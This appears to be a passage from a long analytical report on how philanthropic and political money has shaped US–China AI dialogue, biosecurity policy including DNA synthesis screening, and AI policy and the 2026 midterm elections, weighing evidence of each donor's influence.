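The best recent case is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue." The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running one such dialogue since about 2019, and Founders Pledge once gave it $100,000. Brookings' *From Geneva*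 (2026) features an American who had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years.

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks worked out what each side meant by words such as "autonomy", which officials would have needed to do before agreeing on a text. Shanahan's claim is therefore plausible, but he is judging work he took part in. The two governments may also have found the promise easy to make, since neither seemed to want to let a computer start a nuclear war. The agreement had no means of verification.

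Official talks on AI between the US and China expanded in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. President Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

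Unofficial talks may have prepared the way for this proposal, but the evidence is weaker than for the 2024 agreement. The week before the Washington summit, experts told NPR that the two presidents had little chance of easing the mistrust between their countries over AI. Prominent people in technology and politics had also spent weeks calling for stricter regulation. Founders Pledge had paid the Institute for Security and Technology to plan US–China talks on advanced AI, but there is no public evidence that this grant influenced the proposal. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which the institute published, analyses the summit and notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

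*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce the chance of accidental conflict. The arrangements have no enforcement or verification and don't restrict what either country can build. The incident channel could also have the same problem as the older hotlines. If an American AI system caused damage in China, Beijing might again stay silent while it decided what to demand.

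### Influence, secrecy and spying

Sceptics doubt that participants have enough influence to matter. After the Shanghai meeting, the US State Department said such talks could be beneficial but could not replace negotiations with people authorised to speak for China's government, which compartmentalises nuclear matters. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in US–China dialogues on economics, told NPR that Track II talks can gain time and prepare for new contacts but need some support from both governments to work.

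Founders Pledge advises against funding unofficial talks with no route to policymakers, and recommends that organisers invite people of equal rank and brief officials afterwards. It also thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left, which could leave their American participants with little influence under a Republican president. Its grant to Brookings and the more conservative Hoover Institution helped widen the range of US officials they could brief.

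The strongest evidence of Chinese influence through unofficial channels comes from 2020, when Chinese officials used them to send an urgent message abroad. Foreign ideas going the other way have to pass up through a system in which junior officials risk suspicion for dealing with foreigners. The Soviet example suggests that such ideas can get through, but there is no well-documented recent case in China.

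Secrecy makes the talks possible, because participants would be less candid if they expected to be quoted in the press, but it also makes the talks harder to judge. The public account of the Shanghai meeting comes from two American delegates, because the Chinese delegates did not respond to Reuters. The account of how the 2020 warning was passed on relies largely on one unnamed former policymaker. Freeman and McFarland also say Track II talks played a part in that episode, but both used to work for the US Institute of Peace, a government-funded organisation that supported such exchanges before it closed.

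A funder could still learn more than it usually does if organisers kept a confidential, dated record of each proposal and of the officials they briefed. If a proposal later appeared in a government document, an independent reviewer could check whether it had come up in the dialogue first and ask the officials where they had heard it. This method, a form of process tracing, would be far more informative than the break-even calculation, and the funder could publish the reviewer's conclusions without naming anyone.

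Governments also use these talks for purposes the funders don't share. The Soviet KGB paid for parts of the Western peace movement and placed agents in it. A Reagan administration official called the people who ran Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". One person told Founders Pledge that some US–China dialogues are full of Chinese intelligence officers. The former US officials in Chow's report also saw the new AI talks as a source of information, and supported them because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

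Spying on unofficial talks can sometimes serve their purpose. An American participant in the INHR talks told a reporter that he expected Chinese intelligence to be present and was glad of it, because an agent's report would reach Beijing faster. Such reports can help if the aim is to convince China that the United States is not planning an attack.

Deception is a more serious problem. A delegation that exaggerated its country's military strength could speed up the arms race the talks were meant to slow. Founders Pledge recommends debriefing participants, asking for evidence and comparing claims across several dialogues. These precautions work best when a claim can be checked by other means, such as satellite photographs of missile silos. They are much weaker for AI because satellites can't photograph software, although data centres and chip purchases offer some clues. But unofficial talks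 about AI could also give governments more information that they can't get elsewhere. Most of the fund's dialogue grants in 2025 were at least partly about AI.

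## Funding of biosecurity before and after Covid-19

Biosecurity is work to prevent and prepare for dangerous outbreaks, whether natural or caused by a laboratory accident or an attack. Its private funding has depended heavily on two American donors. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made biosecurity grants from 2000 to 2010. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding the field in 2015 and became the main donor for work on catastrophic biological risk.

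### Sloan's ten years

The Sloan Foundation started its biosecurity programme in 2000, a year before the anthrax attacks, when the US government had no organised approach to biological threats. It spent $44.1 million over the decade. The programme's director explained in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that Sloan studied the field, vetted possible grantees and then invited proposals from a few people and organisations.

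Some of Sloan's money went to preparing the public, including through the federal emergency-advice website Ready.gov. Sloan also paid for Interpol to train police forces in preventing bioterrorism, and worked with engineers on better air filtration for large buildings. Another grant supported the Fink report, in which a committee of scientists set out which kinds of biological experiments are potentially dangerous. Sloan was a major funder of a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center research centre that had opened in 1998 and is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

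Federal spending on biodefence rose by more than 2,000 per cent between 2000 and 2010, according to Sloan. The anthrax attacks are a much more likely cause than Sloan's programme, although Sloan credits the programme with drawing the attention to biological threats that led to the increase. Olsiewski herself said that public concern rises after an attack and fades when several years pass without one. Sloan's early start mattered less, but it meant that experts the foundation supported were already at work when officials suddenly wanted advice.

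Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years, and it closed the programme in 2010. Carnegie and MacArthur had also left biosecurity by 2013. Many of Sloan's grantees carried on, but the Pittsburgh centre came to rely heavily on government grants and contracts.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the centre, which had recently moved to Johns Hopkins, $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant up to then. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that there had been little recent work on biological catastrophes, and not much independent policy research or advocacy on biosecurity in general. Open Philanthropy's staff saw less clear evidence of the centre's recent influence than of its influence in the years around the anthrax attacks. They attributed this to a shortage of money, dependence on government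 contracts and waning official interest.

Most of the grant was core support. About $1.5 million a year would let the centre's staff drop projects they considered less important, and $1.3 million would partly replace money from Pittsburgh. The rest would pay for new staff and project costs. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to give more candid advice once it depended less on government. But the grant would supply two-thirds of the centre's annual budget, which would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so the centre would now depend on Open Philanthropy.

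Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records a second, larger grant. The other main recipient was the biosecurity programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the charity behind the fuel bank.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins centre | $16 million | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | NTI | $6 million | Open Philanthropy |
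| About November 2018 | NTI | $1.9 million | NTI |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins centre | $20.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020, later revised | NTI | $8 million | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | NTI, for work on Covid-19 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Johns Hopkins centre | $10 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | NTI | $7.8 million | Open Philanthropy |

The three Johns Hopkins grants total $46.2 million, slightly more than Sloan spent on its entire programme, not adjusted for inflation. The 2023 grant was half the size of the previous one and also covered three years, so the centre received about $3.4 million a year less from this donor. The NTI grants in the table total $24.2 million, and NTI received at least one more, in December 2021.

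Jaime Yassif, who had investigated the first NTI grant while working at Open Philanthropy, later joined NTI to run the projects that the $1.9 million paid for. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell how independently a funder and its grantees judge each other's work.

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million since the programme began. That total looks out of date, because Coefficient's figures for 2024 to September 2026 add up to at least $245 million, and the grants in the table, all made earlier, add another $70 million.

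### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Both donors paid for work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA from scratch and mails it. The sequences of smallpox and other dangerous viruses are public, so a company that doesn't check its orders might sell part of one by accident.

To screen an order, the company uses software to compare it with known "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Vaccine researchers may need the same sequences, so a match doesn't prove bad intent and someone has to follow it up. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, US rules issued in 2024 let companies exempt matching sequences that pose no known risk of disease or poisoning.

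Those rules called for companies to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The shorter the stretch a company checks, the more pieces a buyer has to join together to avoid detection. But checking shorter stretches tends to produce more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to appear in harmless organisms too.

The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Olsiewski said Sloan's work was part of the reason the government developed it. The guidance was voluntary, but many companies chose to screen.

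NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* describes a working group that NTI and its partners set up in 2019 to make gene synthesis screening easier. The group's work led to the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source screening program. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) launched it in May 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*. An academic paper on the tool, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), lists Open Philanthropy among its three funders.

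AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says that cheap tools have helped DNA screening spread among companies. Besides IBBIS's Commec, it names two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, so companies would have had alternatives without IBBIS. Commec costs little to develop by the standards of this field. In Manifund's *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open source DNA screening tool*, IBBIS asks for $206,000 to $420,500 for another year of development.

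### From guidance to a federal requirement

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the first screening requirement. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. The buyers' duties were to start on 26 April 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security guide for companies and their customers.

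Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves.
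- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

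The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It covers only people and organisations that receive federal research money, so a private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A future president can revise it, and NIST's duties depend on funding that it may not get.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said a would-be attacker could order short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop DNA synthesis machines already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or exchange. She added that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without making it from scratch.

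A bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would extend the requirement to screen gene synthesis orders to every company selling to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening, in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). By mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to combine two bipartisan bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term.

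The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are taking similar steps, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins centre, thinks foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

It is hard to say how much of this the donors caused. The Biden and Trump administrations both acted out of concern about national security, and many DNA companies wanted screening to be mandatory because it put them at a disadvantage against competitors that skipped it. Hopkins cites both as sources of the policy's momentum. The donors' practical contribution is clearer. Their grantees spent years building a free tool and explaining the rules to the companies that had to follow them. But NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre also wrote much of the public analysis of the policy, and no independent evaluation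 has traced particular requirements to particular grants.

Some of the people funding this work now doubt that screening will be enough. Sentinel Bio, another biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030. The day after the new policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that scientists can now assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. They are working on better screening but said they would give it lower priority if it stopped being effective. They also said they knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Tessa Alexanian had joined Sentinel that week after years of building the Common Mechanism, moving from grantee to funder, the opposite of Yassif's move.

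### Advice before and during Covid-19

By the time Covid-19 appeared, Open Philanthropy had been funding biosecurity for about five years. Its grantees had given governments plenty of advice, but there is much less evidence that governments followed it.

In October 2019 NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre published the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of 195 countries by their ability to handle outbreaks. The index found that no country was fully prepared, but it ranked the United States first. More than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. The general warning was right, but the ranking was a poor guide to which countries would do well. Scores reflected a country's laboratories, plans and laws, which are useful only if leaders act on them in time.

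That same month, the Johns Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation ran Event 201, an exercise in which former officials and business leaders responded to a fictional coronavirus pandemic. The organisers recommended keeping travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, and spending more on the capacity to develop and manufacture vaccines quickly. Within months, many governments had closed their borders. The United States did spend heavily on vaccines, but the pandemic gave it obvious reasons to do so regardless of the exercise.

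The two recommendations also show why how much advice governments followed is a poor measure of a grant's value. Experts still disagree about whether closing borders saved lives, so governments may not have been wrong to ignore the advice on travel.

In May 2020, Open Philanthropy gave NTI $500,000, partly for COVID Local, an online tool for local decision-makers. The money could quickly provide guidance for mayors and county officials, but they still had to persuade their residents and find the funds to act on it.

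After the first wave of Covid-19, President Biden's administration proposed $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics. The harm from being unprepared was clear by then, and Open Philanthropy's grantees had policies ready, but Congress never authorised most of the money.

### The FTX money and its collapse

A second group of donors had tried to win that argument through politics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for much of the work of Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that his brother Gabe set up in July 2020. According to *Guarding Against Pandemics*, a fundraising post on an effective altruism forum, the group's lobbying was already well funded. Its political action committee, which supported candidates from both parties, still needed many smaller donors because US law limits how much each person can give.

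The group spent millions on advertisements for Biden's $30 billion plan, according to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed such spending. The Intercept (2022) reported that by August 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried had also put millions into campaigns through the group's committee and another called Protect Our Future.

InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried* lists the brothers' two largest bets. They spent $12 million promoting a California ballot measure to fund public health programmes and virus detection, but its backers postponed it to 2024 because support was weak. They also spent more than $11 million backing a biosecurity expert who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Together the two cost about half as much as Sloan's ten-year programme. They might still have been reasonable bets in advance, since one sympathetic legislator or a permanent state fund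 could have been worth far more than $12 million. But they left behind no centre, software or trained staff comparable to what Sloan and Open Philanthropy had paid for.

Sam and Gabe Bankman-Fried rapidly increased their spending on pandemic prevention in the months before FTX collapsed in November 2022, according to *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, ChainCatcher's translation of a *Washington Post* investigation. Gabe resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics after the collapse, and his interim successor said the group's future was uncertain. The *Post* found that many leaders in pandemic preparedness had received money from FTX's funders or were seeking it.

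FTX's grantees had almost no warning that their funding would end, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees had about three years between learning that the foundation was leaving the field and the end of its final grants. Organisations that had hired staff in expectation of the next FTX payment had to find another donor at the same time as everyone else who had lost FTX money, and few donors of that size remained in the field. Groups that had only hoped for a grant had less to lose, but they also had to change their plans.

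### Worst-case pandemics and other priorities

A field with so few large donors may neglect problems those donors don't care about. Open Philanthropy cared most about pandemics that could threaten civilisation, especially engineered ones. The objection is that its money could draw experts away from likelier outbreaks, vaccines and hospitals. Gronvall made a related point about the government's 2026 screening policy, though not as a criticism of Coefficient. She argued that screening is necessary but that vaccine research and hospital preparedness deserve more resources, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made.

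When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to the Johns Hopkins centre, its staff wrote that the centre seemed to put less weight on catastrophic risks than they did, and that it was open to their continuing input. This difference didn't worry them because they planned to choose priority projects together with the centre. A critic could fairly object that this plan gave the funder too much influence, given how much of the centre's budget the grant supplied.

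There is also no agreed estimate of the danger to justify the donor's preference. Olsiewski knew of no estimate of how likely a bioterrorist attack was, and the experts the centre surveyed in 2015 disagreed considerably.

Open Philanthropy answered that much of the same work helps against both ordinary and catastrophic outbreaks. Disease surveillance, the distribution of medicines and emergency medical teams are useful in an ordinary epidemic and may stop it from becoming a catastrophe. The centre planned to spend a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks. The remaining two-thirds of an $8 million budget is about $5.3 million, which was the centre's entire budget before the grant. If the centre kept to the plan, its spending on general preparedness did not fall.

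That reply is convincing about money but less so about people, because the centre's most experienced staff could still spend less time on ordinary outbreaks, and young researchers may choose subjects that have grants. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Crowding out is less likely outside this small group of policy experts, because familiar diseases already attract far more money than engineered ones.

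Coefficient now says its fund focuses particularly on risks from technology. Some of the work it supports would help in any airborne pandemic, such as affordable respirators for essential workers and ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms. Other work would not help against flu, such as preventing the creation of "mirror bacteria", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The 2017 reply relied on two-thirds of one centre's work being general, but Coefficient hasn't published a similar breakdown for its much larger giving in 2026.

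## Funding of AI policy in Washington

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, became the main donor to AI policy as it had in biosecurity, by starting to fund the field when few others were interested. From 2019 it paid for a think tank, a fellowship programme and research at RAND, which brought people worried about advanced AI into regular contact with officials. By 2026 the AI companies and their staff had far more money than any foundation in the field, and some were spending it on elections.

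### Early donors and their ties to AI companies

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people, but from 2005 the institute worked on the dangers of such systems. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's ideas to this institute and to another at Oxford in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They also write that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which is now part of Google.

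Open Philanthropy formed a similar tie in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five colleagues. These relationships gave Open Philanthropy unusually good information about AI, but also made its later AI policy grants easy for critics to attack.

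### CSET, Horizon and RAND

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | January 2019 | $55 million | Opening the centre and running it for five years |
| CSET | 2021 | About $47 million | Continued support |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND | 2023 | More than $15 million | Research on AI and biosecurity |

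The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy was about twice what the Ford Foundation set aside for arms control centres in 1973, adjusted for inflation. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

CSET's staff published data and reports for officials and translated Chinese policy documents. In some of their early work, they argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of the machines that make advanced computer chips. Saif Khan, who wrote much of this work, then joined the staff of the National Security Council, and in October 2022 the US government imposed such restrictions on China. CSET probably helped with the details, but the idea was not new to officials, since the first Trump administration had already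 pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China the most advanced of these machines.

Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Offices had good reason to take a fellow, since few congressional staff understood AI in 2022 and the fellow cost them nothing. It is hard to tell what the fellows changed because, as with MacArthur's nuclear fellows in Congress, the offices that ask for one probably care about the subject already.

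Matheny left CSET for the White House in 2021 and became president of RAND, a much older and larger research organisation, in 2022. Open Philanthropy made large grants to RAND in 2023. It had also funded CSET under Matheny, a pattern consistent with Karnofsky's preference for backing strong leaders.

### How RAND contributed to Biden's executive order

The best-documented case of one of these grantees influencing a government decision involves President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which also led to the first requirement to screen synthetic DNA. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests.

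That December, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, among them Jeff Alstott, who had previously worked on technology policy at the White House. National security officials had asked RAND for analyses of catastrophic risks from AI. RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part and said that informing policymakers was its job.

This is stronger evidence than most in the field, because the grantee confirmed its role in a particular document. But it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money caused the requirement. The RAND grants date from the same year as the order, so they can't have paid for much of the experience that made Alstott and Matheny useful. Both men had worked in the White House, and officials might have consulted them without the grants. The administration was also already moving in this direction. In July 2023, the leading companies had promised Biden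 that they would test their models and share information about risks. The grants may have let RAND answer faster and in more detail, as Carnegie's money did for the Harvard team in 1991.

President Trump, who had withdrawn the United States from the Iran agreement after succeeding Obama, also revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

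### Criticism from 2023 and the replies

*Politico* had already reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of Horizon fellows in the defence, homeland security and state departments and on congressional committees that would write AI laws. Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a citizen reading a bill would not have known who had paid the person who worked on it. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon said that it did not promote particular policies.

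Those replies address direct instructions from donors but don't fully address selection. A programme aimed at people interested in advanced AI will attract many who already think it dangerous, so fellows can hold views a donor likes without being told to.

Other critics thought these groups had too narrow a view of risk. Researchers who studied discrimination by AI systems objected that hypothetical disasters were taking attention from people AI was already harming. Campos and Schiff report the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and partly blame the rationalists, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and prefers to settle moral questions by calculation. They add that relatively few people at the two founding institutes had a background in technical AI research. But they also note that both camps want some of the same things, including independent audits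 of AI systems.

Critics also suspected that strict rules would protect the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams, from smaller rivals. Anthropic (2026) answered a version of this charge when it began funding political advocacy, saying that its proposals would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Such rules would give small developers little to fear. But Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on rivals' attempts to copy models by collecting their answers, and both would protect its business from Chinese competitors. These policies may still be right, but it is hard to fully accept Anthropic's statement that they are not for its benefit.

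### The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 senior officials publicly criticised effective altruism, the movement many of these donors and grantees come from. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It grew out of a pledge, launched at Oxford in 2009, to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous".

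Forlini links the campaign to the administration's opposition to AI regulation. Officials feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned loudly about AI that month, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Attacking an unfamiliar and mostly left-leaning movement was easier than arguing with the companies' chief executives about the danger.

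Some of the attacks were about the movement's views on other subjects. In October Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared how bad an adult's death is with how bad an infant's is. The post was about choosing charities, not AI safety. Health economists make similar comparisons when they allocate money.

There is little sign that the campaign changed public opinion. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. But an expert whose grant marks them as an opponent of the administration may lose access to the officials they were paid to advise, and charities also have to consider the reported plans to revoke tax exemptions.

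In the conservative press, Crozier (2026) made a more specific complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objecting that organisations warning about AI were backed by allies of Anthropic. The complaint resembles *Politico*'s criticism of 2023 and has some force whatever its motives, because readers may give a warning more weight if they think its sponsors have no connection to a company competing in the industry.

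Journalism raises the same problem. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, will spend that sum by the end of 2027 on coverage of AI in mainstream and independent outlets. This is about 14 times what Ploughshares gave NPR in a decade. A few donors in the field also support many of the experts whom reporters call. To avoid repeating NPR's mistake, a newsroom that takes a grant would need to disclose both the grant and the donors' support for the experts it quotes.

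### From grants to elections

US law bars charities, including private foundations, from supporting or opposing candidates, so donors who want to influence an election have to do it another way. One option is to fund a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Individuals can also give limited amounts directly to candidates.

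The AI industry moved first when Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. It supports light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to punish lawmakers who push for state rules. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 opposing the industry's critics and supporting its allies in both parties.

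People who favoured regulation feared that the mere threat of an expensive advertising campaign would keep politicians quiet. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said he began giving because he didn't want politicians to feel they "can't say anything" (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Other donors gave the same reason. Research grants do little to counter this pressure, because a senator may agree with a report on AI risk and still say nothing for fear of a $10 million advertising campaign.

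Anthropic responded by giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group led by strategists from both parties. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. But Public First also has a network of super PACs, to which Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Money is interchangeable to some extent, as it is when two foundations fund a project that includes lobbying. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors can put more of their money into elections, so the restriction separates Anthropic from the election campaign less clearly than it seems to.

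### What each side spent

No single source counts both sides' money in the same way.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs on both sides, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White |
| Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | $48 million | Curi |
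| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | *WIRED* |

The $48 million includes gifts from individuals as well as spending by groups, so subtracting it from the $79 million would not give the industry's share. Still, the industry doesn't seem to have outspent its opponents by much, if at all, although it had been expected to. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

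Much of the money went to a single primary, in which Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress in the 12th District. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which draws on federal filings, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Even the lower figure is more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

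Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed one opponent without getting a friendlier candidate in his place. Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Bores over another candidate who took the issue seriously, which looks like poor value unless Bores would have been a far more effective legislator. The Bankman-Fried brothers had made a similar bet in Oregon in 2022, with the same result.

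### Results of the November midterms

The industry's committees became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PAC spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of Leading the Future's other general election money went to safe seats, where donations can't change the result but may earn the winner's gratitude.

It lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", but the Democrat, Annie Andrews, won. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October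 that AI money in politics was not working.

*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from an AI safety group, reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favour rules on AI and data centres, won all six midterm races it entered. But a committee can easily inflate its win rate by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Without knowing how close Tomorrow Together's races were, we can conclude little from its six wins.

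Most Republicans backed by safety groups or the AI industry in the closest races lost, probably because it was a bad year for their party. Hiscott and Hendrycks say it is unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the two industries in the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in that count came from cryptocurrency, so it isn't good evidence about AI spending alone.

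Election results also don't fully measure whether the industry's strategy worked. If Leading the Future frightened some candidates into silence, it succeeded with them whether or not they won. Nobody has measured how often this happened. The defeats should make the next threat less convincing, which may matter more to Eliosoff and the other donors than winning any seat.

Party politics limits what either side can do with its victories. Leading the Future pointed out that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and so support from both parties. Public First works with both parties. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and raised $11.7 million, opposed some Democrats but also urged Democrats to use AI as an issue against Republican leaders. That strategy could win seats, but AI safety could become a Democratic cause, as the Iran agreement did.

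### The new AI fortunes

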